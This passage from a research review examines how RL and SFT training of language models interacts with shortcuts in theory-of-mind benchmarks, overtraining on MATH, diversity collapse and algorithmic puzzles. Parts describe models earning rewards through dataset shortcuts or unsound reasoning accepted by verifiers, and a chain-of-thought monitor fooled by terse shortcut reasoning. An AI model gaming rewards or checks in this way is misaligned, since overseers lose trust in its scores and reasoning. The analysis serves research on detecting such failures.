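The kitchen story shows how the rule works and why its wording needs care. Emma leaves while the pear is in the red box, Jack moves it to the blue box and leaves, and then Noah moves it to the green box and leaves. In the question "Where does Emma think Jack thinks Noah thinks the pear is?", the outermost agent would normally be Emma, the first person named. The pear was in the red box when she left, so the rule gives the red box, which is correct. In the reversed question, "Where does Noah think Jack thinks Emma thinks the pear is?", the outermost agent is Noah, so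 the rule gives the green box, but the correct answer is still the red box.

Real HiToM questions have the same problem. Lu and colleagues print one that asks where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks a tangerine is. The tangerine is in the red drawer when Oliver leaves for the last time, but the right answer is the blue pantry, where it was when Chloe left. She takes no part in the later rounds. The description by He and colleagues suggests that they pick the characters at random and have each one move the object half the time. If so, in simple one-round stories, a rule based on the first person named would get every first-order question right but only about 43% of the fourth-order ones, the reverse of the reported pattern.

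One rule that fits these examples depends on which of the people named in the question was the first to leave for good. The answer is where the object was when that person left. In the kitchen story, that person is Emma, whatever order the names appear in.

There is a reason this rule works in simple HiToM stories. Until the first of the named people leaves, they all see the same events and see each other watching. Whoever leaves first learns nothing new after that, and the others know it. If that person is the outermost one in the question, she has no reason to think anything has changed. So the answer is the same in every order of nesting, and we can find it by checking which named person leaves first and which container holds the object at that point, without considering anyone's beliefs about beliefs.

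The rule is still a shortcut in the sense used here, because it relies on a regularity of the template, in which people who leave don't find out what happens next. Suppose Emma stops at the kitchen window, where Jack and Noah can both see her, and watches Jack move the pear to the blue box. Noah now thinks that Jack thinks that Emma thinks the pear is in the blue box, but the rule still gives the red one. A model that had learned to track what each person saw would still answer correctly.

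Announcements can also break the rule. Suppose Jack falsely announces that the pear is in a yellow box. In HiToM, people believe someone who left after them. Emma left before Jack, so she believes him, and Jack thinks that Emma thinks the pear is in the yellow box. Half of HiToM's stories contain announcements, so the reported 99% is surprisingly high, unless announcements rarely change the higher-order answers or the test used mainly stories without them.

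An even cruder rule would account for much of the inverted curve. The rule ignores the names in the question and always answers with where the object was when the first character in the story left. Under the same assumptions as before (one-round stories, no announcements, and ignoring moves back to an earlier container), it would answer the following shares of questions correctly.

| Belief order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
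|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the crude rule | 39% | 61% | 78% | 90% |

For example, 80% of fourth-order questions name the first character to leave, and in half of the rest, that character didn't move the object, so the next one found it in the same place. The accuracy of Sarangi and Salam's model trained on orders one to three also rose with every order, but its 73.3% accuracy on first-order questions is too high for it to have used only this rule.

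### Auditing a dataset for shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues then looked for shortcuts in eight theory-of-mind datasets with a two-part audit. In one part, they give a language model a small, varied sample of questions with answers and ask it to suggest rules that might predict the answers without theory of mind. They turn each suggestion into a short program that does no learning and run it on questions outside the sample. The audit accepts a rule $h$ as a plausible shortcut if

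$$A(h) - A_0 \geq 0.2$$

where $A(h)$ is the rule's accuracy. The baseline $A_0$ is the accuracy of random guessing or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. The difference must also be statistically significant, and the group repeats the search three times.

The other part looks for superficial features, such as an option's length or the number of words that it shares with the story, that predict whether the option is right. The measure is mutual information, which expresses how much knowing the feature $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

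$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

Here $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ is the entropy of the label, which measures our uncertainty about it, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the feature. Dividing their difference by $H(Y)$ gives a score between 0 (the feature gives no information about the label) and 1 (the feature determines the label). The audit flags a dataset if the average score over the features is at least 0.15.

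Suppose half the options are right and half are wrong, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. A feature with two equally common values predicts the label correctly 80% of the time. Once we know the feature, the remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

so the feature removes 0.28 bits and scores 0.28. For a feature of this kind, the threshold of 0.15 corresponds to an accuracy of about 72%.

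Both parts can miss regularities that give away answers. The second part averages scores over features, so a feature that scores 0.28 and a useless one average 0.14, and the dataset passes. A dataset also passes if one feature reveals every answer but the other six are useless. In the first part, no rule can beat the baseline by 0.2 if the most common answer is right more than 80% of the time. For example, this part would pass ExploreToM's yes/no questions if they were a separate dataset, even though always answering "yes" gets 85% of them right.

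Four datasets failed the audit. The table gives the most important rules that Zhong and colleagues found in them.

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM | Where the object was when the "outermost agent" left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | For rooms, the only or most prominent room; for containers, the last one mentioned | 87% |
| ToMi | Final container if the question contains "really" or "now"; first container if it contains "beginning" | 75% |
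| FANToM | "Yes" if a person's name appears in the relevant excerpt; on fact questions, never the option that the text "does not provide" the information | 86% where the rules apply |

These rules differ in significance. ToMi is an older set of short stories about moved objects. A question like "Where is the apple really?" doesn't involve beliefs, and a model that answers with the final container has understood it correctly. The 75% therefore indicates that much of ToMi doesn't test theory of mind, which is a different fault from rewarding a wrong method. ExploreToM's last-container rule is a clearer case of a wrong method, since it gets 72% of the container questions right while ignoring who saw the last move.

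The four datasets that passed are OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM. ToMATO consists of conversations with questions about what the speakers believe, want, feel, intend or know, while MMToM and MuMA-ToM add video. Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions which only require tracking where things are tend to have shortcuts, while questions about intentions are more robust. They call these four datasets "shortcut-free", but acknowledge that their audit may have missed some shortcuts.

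OpenToM may also contain a shortcut. After SFT on bare answers, a 3B model's accuracy on first-order questions about whether an object is still in its original place rose from 51% to 100%. Lu and colleagues also saw a small model score very high without written reasoning on HiToM, where there was a shortcut. However, the OpenToM questions may just be easy once a model has practised them.

All three datasets that Sarangi and Salam used for training failed the audit, while OpenToM, which they used for testing and which comes from a separate source, passed. This fits their result, because rules about departures or the last container mentioned would not help on OpenToM. Hou, Huang and colleagues also conclude, in *ToM-Synth*, that benchmarks make poor training data, finding that training on them leads to narrow overfitting instead of robust theory of mind. These datasets were designed mainly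 to test models, and the regularities matter far more in training, so Zhong and colleagues do not blame the datasets' creators for them.

### Training on flawed data

To measure how shortcuts affect training, Zhong and colleagues trained models on ExploreToM and tested them on HiToM. They started from the same model as Sarangi and Salam and from a smaller 3B version, and used GRPO for reinforcement learning. They compared reinforcement learning with a chain of thought, reinforcement learning with only a final answer, and SFT on bare answers. Each figure is a percentage averaged over three runs.

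| Training | 7B, ExploreToM | 7B, HiToM | 3B, ExploreToM | 3B, HiToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 43.6 | 49.5 | 38.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 94.3 | 35.3 | 93.2 | 31.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 96.1 | 34.0 | 95.8 | 32.0 |
| SFT | 95.8 | 34.2 | 96.4 | 32.5 |

Accuracy on HiToM fell by 6 to 10 points in all six cases, which is stronger evidence of harm than one drop in one run. The harm is not specific to reinforcement learning, since SFT did about as much damage.

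The harm also appeared within two epochs, the length of all these runs. Sarangi and Salam's ExploreToM model, trained for up to ten epochs, lost about as much on HiToM, falling from 44.4% to 37.1%. The two experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, but nothing in them suggests that this kind of harm requires prolonged training.

It is less certain what the models lost, because HiToM has a shortcut of its own. A model that has learned to pick the last container mentioned will do badly on questions whose answers usually come from early in the story. This mismatch may explain part of the drop without any loss of theory of mind. A test on OpenToM or ToMATO would have been more informative.

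The flawed data also hid differences that appear on cleaner data. The 3B model did as well as the 7B model, and writing out the reasoning slightly lowered the score. Zhong and colleagues had a stronger language model rate the chains of thought. The chains' logical consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10, while their faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8. The researchers explain that a model using a shortcut writes so little that it doesn't need to make up facts. A monitor that checked only for invented details would have scored these chains higher than the original ones.

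### Training on cleaner data

Reinforcement learning with a chain of thought did better than SFT on the datasets that passed the audit. The table shows the 7B results on OpenToM and ToMATO, in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | OpenToM | 46.4 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| OpenToM, first order only | OpenToM, second order | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
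| ToMATO | ToMATO | 67.5 | 87.9 | 90.0 |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

Writing out the reasoning now helped a great deal. When the model gave answers without written reasoning, reinforcement learning reached 78.7% on OpenToM, less than SFT. Zhong and colleagues use these results to explain why Lu and colleagues had found SFT just as good as reinforcement learning. The earlier study had used only datasets that failed the audit.

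Training settings may explain part of the disagreement. Lu and colleagues used a learning rate twenty times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning, while Zhong and colleagues used a rate twenty times lower for SFT. In each study the method that did better also had the higher rate, so neither is a clean comparison of the two methods. But suitable rates differ between methods, and SFT still did slightly better on ExploreToM in the later study, so learning rates can't be the whole explanation.

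The model practised only on first-order questions, yet its score on second-order ones rose from 45.7% to 74.3%, a large gain. However, both sets of questions come from the same dataset, so the second-order questions may share regularities with the training questions, as HiToM's held-out fourth-order questions did. Zhong and colleagues could not test higher orders on clean data because every available dataset that goes beyond the second order has serious shortcuts.

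Transfer to another dataset is a harder test, and the gains are much smaller. Training on OpenToM raised the ToMATO score by 2.9 points, whereas training on ToMATO itself raised it by 22.5. The gain on ExploreToM was 9 points, but ExploreToM failed the audit, and simple rules answer 87% of its questions correctly. A model might improve on it by reading more carefully which room or container the story mentions, without better understanding what anyone believes. Zhong and colleagues warn that differences in stories, question templates and labels make these tests an imperfect measure of transferable skill.

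This leaves ToMATO as the only test of text-based transfer from one clean dataset to another. The gain of 2.9 points is hardly larger than the changes in Sarangi and Salam's experiment, where the OpenToM scores of seven models trained on flawed data changed by between −2.3 and +2.6 points. The new figure is more reliable than a single score because it averages three runs, but the gain is small for a model whose accuracy on its own dataset nearly doubled.

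The best evidence that the model learned more than a shortcut comes from counterfactual rewrites. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 find the words in a story that decide the answer and change them so that a different answer became right, for instance by replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 81.2%, and the SFT model's from 83.1% to 66.0%. On ToMATO, the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 85.3%, and the SFT model's from 87.9% to 73.8%.

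Average accuracy gives only a minimum for how often a model gets both versions of the same story right. On OpenToM, the reinforcement-learning model got 10.9% of the originals and 18.8% of the rewrites wrong. Even if these errors all fell on different stories, the model would still have answered both versions correctly in 70.4% of cases, so when it got the original right, it also got the rewrite right at least 79% of the time. For SFT, the same calculation gives a minimum of 59%.

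These results exclude only answering rules that ignore the changed words. A model that has learned to associate "dislike" with a negative attitude will correctly change its answer when "dislike" replaces "like", whether or not it tracks what the character knows. Edits that change who saw an event, such as the window in the kitchen story, would test belief tracking more strictly.

The chains of thought also improved. On OpenToM, their rating for logical consistency rose from 4.2 to 8.3 out of 10, and their rating for faithfulness rose from 2.2 to 9.4. When Zhong and colleagues gave the untrained model these chains without the final answers, its accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. As in the similar experiment by Lu and colleagues, the chain may already contain the answer, so the ratings are probably better evidence of improvement than the gain in accuracy. In about 15% of the errors the group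 examined by hand, the model reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the failures come from shortcuts in the data and not from the training method. Their ExploreToM results partly support this, since all three methods did similar harm there. But SFT on OpenToM, which passed the audit, lowered the ToMATO score by 10.7 points, more than any method trained on ExploreToM lowered the HiToM score. Using data without known shortcuts evidently didn't prevent harm, and the choice of method determined whether training produced a loss or a small gain.

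OpenToM also differs from ExploreToM in style, question types and story length, any of which could affect what a model learns. To isolate the shortcut's effect, an experimenter could alter HiToM's generator so that characters sometimes come back or watch through a window, train one model on these stories and another on the ordinary ones, and test both on ToMATO.

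## Training for many epochs on the same mathematics problems

The theory-of-mind experiments do not settle how training length affects the results. Sarangi and Salam's curves stayed mostly flat over ten epochs, while Zhong and colleagues saw harm within two. Mathematics offers better evidence because several groups have trained models on the same problems for much longer and tested them during training.

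Longer training can have three outcomes that are easy to confuse. The model may plateau, or stop improving. It may lose diversity and keep giving the same few solutions, so extra attempts at a hard problem help less. Or it may learn a shortcut. The table shows how each outcome would change a model's scores between an early and a late checkpoint.

| Outcome | First try, new problems from the same source | First try, other sources | At least one success in 256 tries |
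|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Level | Level | Level |
| Loss of diversity | Level or higher | Level or higher | Lower |
| Learned shortcut | Higher | Level or lower | Depends on the shortcut |

The table leaves out the score on the training problems because it can rise in all three cases. A widening gap between training and test scores therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned a shortcut.

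### Twenty epochs on 7,500 problems

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for 20 epochs on the roughly 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. Each step used 1,024 problems with 8 rollouts each, so an epoch took about 7 steps and the full run took 140.

For the first five epochs, the model improved on both the training problems and a validation set. After that, its success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while validation accuracy stayed at about 72%. Chen, Zheng and colleagues call this overtraining, which means continuing to update the model after the measure of interest has stopped improving.

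After epoch 5, the model improved only on the problems it had practised, which is overfitting in the strict sense. Learning a shortcut based on some regularity of MATH should have raised the validation score too, because the validation set, MATH-500, comes from the same collection as the training problems.

Results on problems from other sources don't suggest a shortcut either. Average first-try accuracy on OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) and MinervaMath (undergraduate mathematics and science problems) was 26.5% before training, 37.3% at epoch 5 and 37.7% at epoch 20. Some of the early gain probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, but the last 15 epochs didn't reduce first-try accuracy.

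The repeated epochs wasted a lot of effort on problems the model could already solve. Over the run, the share of the weight in the updates that went to problems the model solved in at least 7 of 8 rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. GRPO compares each reward with the rest of its group, so a group of eight correct rollouts has no effect on the model. This run's final scores match those of the study's REINFORCE method, which compares each reward with a running average, so even a group without mistakes keeps reinforcing the solutions the model already tends to produce.

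### More reliable on the first try, less successful in 256

On the same two benchmarks, pass@256 fell from 79.7% before training to 75.2% at epoch 5 and 70.6% at epoch 20. About half of the drop came in the first five epochs, while first-try accuracy was still rising steeply.

To see how the two scores can move in opposite directions, suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try. Its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

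$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ = 1/8, the chance that all $k$ = 256 attempts fail is about 1.4 in a quadrillion. So once a model gets even one of eight rollouts right, more practice on that problem can hardly raise pass@256. But each update still makes the model favour the solutions it samples most often, and this narrowing can carry over to other problems.

For example, suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 40% to 60% and lowers it on a harder one from 1% to 0.1%. Average first-try accuracy rises from about 20% to 30%, but the chance of solving the harder problem at least once in 256 tries drops from 92% to 23%.

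In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) analysed how training can make rare solutions less likely. In their simplified model of a single update, sampled answers always push the total probability of a correct answer upwards, but correct answers that aren't sampled can become less likely. A solution with a probability of 1% goes unsampled 85% of the time with 16 rollouts, but only 0.6% of the time with 512.

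First-try accuracy can keep rising while diversity falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also tested W-RF, a version of REINFORCE that gives less weight to correct rollouts, at several points in a 20-epoch run. Each cell gives first-try accuracy, then pass@256, in percent.

| Epochs | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
| 5 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
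| 10 | 75.6 / 96.0 | 37.3 / 74.9 | 37.6 / 78.3 |
| 20 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |

Between epochs 5 and 20, first-try accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points on all three benchmarks, while pass@256 fell by 1.5 to 3.7 points. A user who needs one good answer would therefore prefer the model from epoch 20, while a user who can check hundreds of answers would prefer an earlier one. The smaller changes between rows mean little, because the study's main comparison gives scores for the same method after 20 epochs that differ from these by up to a point.

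### When a higher training reward does not help on tests

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, approached the gap between training and test scores by editing the model's weights during training. A layer's weights form a matrix, and training adds a change ΔW to it. Singular value decomposition splits this change into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size:

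$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots$$

Each term is a rank-1 matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Every ten steps, Ye and colleagues kept only the first term, scaled it up to the size of the full change and continued training from there. They tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

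Ordinary GRPO had clearly higher training rewards than the version with substitution, but the two differed only marginally on test questions. Ye and colleagues conclude that part of ordinary GRPO's training reward comes from fitting the training set in ways that don't carry over to new questions, which they call implicit reward overfitting.

If they are right, training reward is a poor guide for choosing between methods or checkpoints, because the run with the lower reward may be just as good. Ordinary GRPO did about as well on the tests, so the result doesn't show that the extra reward did any damage. It also isn't evidence of a shortcut, because the Countdown test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, and a rule that exploited the dataset would have raised the test score as well as the training reward.

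Something other than overfitting could also explain a gap between training and test performance. In the first pass through a dataset, the model is rewarded on questions it hasn't practised yet, so memorising them can't raise its reward. A gap that appears that early would need another cause, such as a difference in how the model samples its answers in training and in testing.

When Ye and colleagues reduced the finished model Qwen2.5-7B-R1 to its rank-1 change, its score fell from 77.4% to 73.2% on a safety benchmark and from 74.3% to 71.2% on the general-knowledge test MMLU. They believe the smaller, discarded terms preserve abilities outside mathematics. Scaling up the one remaining term could also have caused some of the decline.

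*RLoop* (2025) describes a related problem as "RL overfitting" and links it to forgetting, in which a model loses solutions it found earlier in the run. As a remedy, the paper proposes alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning phases that consolidate what the model has found.

### Repeated solutions and lucky answers

Training on a question also makes the model's responses to it more alike. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps and compared its responses on trained questions with those on unseen ones. They counted short sequences of mathematical text that recurred across many responses to the same question. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 for trained questions and from 840 to 3,476 for unseen ones.

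The increase on unseen questions was about 70% as large, so most of this convergence is a general change in how the model writes. The rest seems to come from practising the particular question. When the researchers grouped responses by their line of reasoning, 45% of trained questions had at most two groups, compared with 22% of unseen ones. These percentages are consistent with 22 and 11 out of 49 questions, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

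Zhang and colleagues used the effect to detect which questions a model had been trained on, by sampling several responses to each question and counting the edits needed to turn one into another. When given one question from the training data and one unseen question, the method picked the training question 70% of the time on average, ranging from 57% to 80% across models. For the published models, the unseen questions came from other collections, some of them very hard, which may have made the responses to those questions more varied. The method also worked in controlled tests on logic puzzles, though in one case it did barely better than guessing.

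Similar responses can all be sound. A student who solves every quadratic equation with the same formula shows little variety but isn't taking a shortcut. A response that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning and still earns the full reward is more worrying.

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many such responses on hard problems that the models failed to learn. A problem counted as hard if the model initially solved it less than 10% of the time. It was "unlearnable" if the model occasionally earned a reward on it in training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end of each of three runs. Unlearnable problems made up 30% of the hard problems for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 22% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 17% for Qwen2.5-3B.

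One problem asks for the volume of the region where $|x+y+z|+|x+y-z| \leq 8$ and $x$, $y$ and $z$ are not negative. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, so its volume is 32. In the printed response, the model describes the region as a square and gives two of its corners forbidden negative coordinates. It then calculates an area of 256 and multiplies it by an unexplained 1/8 to get 32, which the verifier accepts.

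The responses look more like lucky hits than shortcuts, because the success rate on these problems stayed low. A shortcut in the sense used here has to predict the right answer on many questions, so a model that found one would start earning more rewards. Chen, He and Zhao suggest instead that the model is exploiting "some ungeneralizable shortcut solution or bag of heuristics".

Their analysis of the updates supports this reading. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, they calculated the weight changes that would make correct answers to each problem more likely. The changes for easy problems were similar to one another, but the changes for each unlearnable problem had little in common with those for any other problem. If the unlearnable problems shared a regularity, we would expect rewarded responses to those problems to change the weights in similar ways.

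Giving the model more right answers to learn from didn't close the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems. The researchers replayed earlier successes so that each group contained one right rollout and seven wrong ones, and in another test they raised the group size to 64. Loosening the limits on how far the model could change made no difference either.

A footnote in the study is more relevant to the claim about prolonged training. When Chen, He and Zhao trained for longer, the reward on some unlearnable problems suddenly jumped while validation performance dropped. They give no figures. The validation problems resembled the training problems, so a shortcut that worked on both should have raised the validation score. It is more likely that the model memorised answers, and in this case that seems to have hurt its validation performance.

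### Long runs that kept improving

The most extreme form of repetition is training on a single problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a question about the wind pressure on a sail. Each step used 128 copies of the question, with 8 rollouts per copy. In another run with a different question, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 different problems.

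By step 100, the model in the sail run was answering its training question correctly almost every time. Over the next 1,440 steps, its average on six mathematics benchmarks still rose by 3.4 points. In the other run, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Overfitting to the sail question became visible only after about 1,400 steps, or 180,000 passes through the one-question dataset. The model's answers to that question then mixed the right calculation with multilingual gibberish, but it still answered test questions normally.

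A perfect shortcut was available throughout, because always answering 12.8 would have earned the full reward. The model didn't carry this rule over to other questions. It could already do most of the work on the training question, and only the final cube root gave it trouble, so rewarded responses usually contained sensible reasoning as well as the number. (A more exact answer would have been 12.7, so the reward even favoured a slight error.)

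Much of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. Wang and colleagues found that MATH-500 accuracy rose by 27.4 points when training included only an incentive for more varied text, with no reward for right answers. For some training questions, they attribute most of the improvement to better answer formatting. The experiment is still strong evidence that repetition by itself does not ruin performance on other questions.

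The run on 1,209 problems lasted 2,000 steps of 128 problems each, or about 210 epochs. Test scores stopped improving after step 1,000 and started to drop before training accuracy levelled off. At its best checkpoint for mathematics, the model scored 42.2% on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, down from 48.0% before training, whereas training on the single sail question raised the score to 52.0%. The drop is a real loss outside mathematics, but one checkpoint isn't enough to tell whether it grew with training.

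The best-known long training run on varied data is NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems from five areas. The gains are in percentage points over the starting model.

| Area | Training problems | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | 14.7 |
| Programming | 24,000 | 13.9 |
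| Science | 25,000 | 25.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | 54.8 |
| Following instructions | 10,000 | 18.1 |

To keep the model's responses varied, NVIDIA used a high sampling temperature, skipped problems that the model always or never solved, and added a small penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The developers occasionally replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained, especially when validation scores fell or stopped improving. One such reset restored programming performance after a sharp decline.

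According to *Scaling Up RL*, the penalty also reduces overfitting to misleading rewards. But its strength is only 0.0001, a tenth of the strength that made almost no difference to the shortcut in the toy model, and each reset lets the model drift further. The variety of problems is a more plausible protection, because a rule that works on only one type of puzzle gets no reward on the others.

These gains are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear, because the largest is on the kinds of puzzles the model practised, and the developers used parts of their test benchmarks to decide when to intervene. Liu and colleagues put the run at 3,000 steps. Although that is long, it amounts to fewer than six passes through the data at the 256 problems per step given in NVIDIA's report, compared with twenty in the overtraining study.

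The model plateaued after those 3,000 steps. Further training with 16 rollouts per problem moved its mathematics average from 61.69% to 62.08% and then to 62.02%. Liu and colleagues describe this as degradation, but the scores are practically level. With 512 rollouts per problem, the average reached 62.85%.

*RLVE* (2025) compares two ways to continue training the saturated model. Another 3,600 hours of processor time on the original problems raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 points, while about 1,100 hours on newly generated problems, whose difficulty adapted to the model, raised it by 3.37 points. The model could still improve, so the plateau came at least partly from the data. The comparison doesn't show how much of the larger gain came from new problems and how much from better-chosen difficulty.

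None of these runs shows a shortcut that grows with training. However, they weren't designed to detect one, and competition problems may not contain a regularity as strong as HiToM's. The early harm from training on ExploreToM suggests that exploitable regularities in the data matter more than the number of epochs, although a rare shortcut may need a long run to become common.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

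Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can teach a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. According to Chen, Zheng and colleagues, Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLVR adds no reasoning ability beyond the base model's, because trained models often do worse than their base models when both get many tries at a problem.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues object that the total number of problems solved can fall even as the model solves new ones. They identified 265 problems from three benchmarks that the base model failed in all 256 tries. The trained model solved 70 of them at least once after two epochs, and 38 after twenty. By then, it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

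Chance explains some of these changes. A model that solves a problem on average once in 300 tries will often fail 256 times in a row and then succeed at least once in the next 256 tries. If its ability hasn't changed, a single success is equally likely to occur in either set of 256 tries. Five successes would all occur in the later set only about 3% of the time. Of the 38 problems gained, just 3 had five or more successes.

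The base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times, but there were only 3 comparably strong gains. By chance alone, we would expect as many strong gains as strong losses, so this imbalance is good evidence that the model lost real coverage. The 3 strong gains are too few to establish that it learned anything new.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also trained only on problems where all eight rollouts were wrong. With no correct rollouts to reinforce, the update can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. After this training, pass@256 was higher than the base model's on two hard benchmarks. A refined method that concentrates on problems with few or no correct rollouts matched the base model's pass@256 on OlympiadBench and beat it by 0.2 points on MinervaMath and 10 points on AIME 2025. The 10-point difference is 3 of 30 problems, and the study ran each method only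 once.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, argue the opposite from similarly modest numbers. They followed the small model OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more of the 128 problems in this test. They take the high coverage as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but we would also expect coverage to rise if the model had learned something.

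The researchers also inserted arithmetic mistakes into solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at every checkpoint, which suggests that training didn't change how the model represents these errors. However, a model could learn new ways to solve problems without getting better at representing the inserted mistakes.

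*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) separates gains in formatting from gains in reasoning. Short training mainly taught the model to present its answers correctly. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under format-lenient scoring, so longer training did more than improve presentation. But the base model could solve all 29 newly solved GSM8K problems within 64 tries, so in this case training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

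*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new ability. Its experiments used artificial tasks to control what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. Pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the new tasks were slightly harder than the earlier ones. There was no gain when the earlier training already covered the new tasks or when the new tasks were far too hard.

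This could explain much of the disagreement. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve 96.2% of MATH-500 within 256 tries, so it had little left to discover by training on MATH. Such a run provides little evidence about what RLVR could do with problems slightly too hard for a model.

Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of ability because it counts lucky answers, such as the volume of 32, as full successes. The base model gets 256 tries at each problem, and the answers are often small whole numbers, so some of its successes are probably guesses. Some of the coverage lost in training may be guesses too. To find out how much, researchers would have to read the rare correct solutions as well as count them.

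## Two algorithmic puzzles solved with and without the algorithm

*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) uses two puzzles for which a program can largely distinguish lucky answers from sound ones. Each puzzle asks for a number and the list of items behind it, and the puzzle generator keeps only instances with exactly one best list. A correct number with a wrong list therefore suggests that the answer may have been lucky.

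### The puzzles by hand

Activity scheduling asks for the largest set of activities that don't overlap. One printed instance, sorted here by end time, has five activities.

| Activity | Start | End | In the best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 04:48 | 06:14 | yes |
| 1 | 06:09 | 07:24 | no |
| 2 | 07:13 | 08:23 | yes |
| 3 | 07:29 | 09:28 | no |
| 4 | 08:24 | 10:18 | yes |

The standard method goes down this list and takes every activity that starts no earlier than the previous choice ends. It takes 5, skips 1 (which starts five minutes too early), takes 2, skips 3 and takes 4. The number is 3 and the list is 5, 2, 4. The method works because the activity that ends first leaves the most time for the others.

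The other puzzle is to find the longest increasing subsequence of a column of numbers, which is the longest list we can get by crossing out numbers until the rest increase from top to bottom. To find it, we note for each number the length of the longest increasing list that ends there. In the column 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the first three numbers get 1 because nothing smaller comes before them. Next, 452 gets 2 because it can follow 335, and 606 gets 3 because it can follow 452. The longest increasing subsequence is 335, 452, 606, which has length 3.

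The length alone is easy to guess. According to entry *A047874* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, 13 of the 24 orderings of four numbers have a longest increasing subsequence of length 2, so always answering "2" is right 54% of the time. For five numbers, always answering "3" is right in 61 of 120 cases, or 51%.

These figures are only an illustration, because Alam and Rastogi used columns of 5 to 16 numbers and discarded those with several equally long subsequences. With four numbers, only 10 orderings have a single longest subsequence of at least two numbers, and in 6 of them its length is 3, so always answering "3" would be right 60% of the time. The filter makes the list checkable, but in this small case it also makes the length easier to guess.

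### Rewarding the number or the list

Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 20 epochs on about 1,500 instances of each puzzle. The test instances, 462 schedules and 428 columns, differed in length from the training instances. Half of all prompts included a hint that described the algorithm, but the hint did not significantly change test accuracy.

The answer-only reward gave 1 for the right number, and the exact-list reward gave 1 for the right list. The prefix reward gave the fraction of the right list that the response matched before its first mistake, minus 0.1 if the response's list had the wrong length. If the right list is 5, 2, 4, the response "5, 2" earns 2/3 − 0.1 ≈ 0.57.

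In testing, the model answered each question 256 times. The table shows self-consistency, the percentage of questions for which the model's most frequent answer was right.

| Reward in training | Schedule, number | Schedule, list | Subsequence, number | Subsequence, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 68 | 34 | 58 | 8 |
| Exact list | 74 | 72 | 63 | 42 |
| Prefix | 75 | 71 | 70 | 40 |

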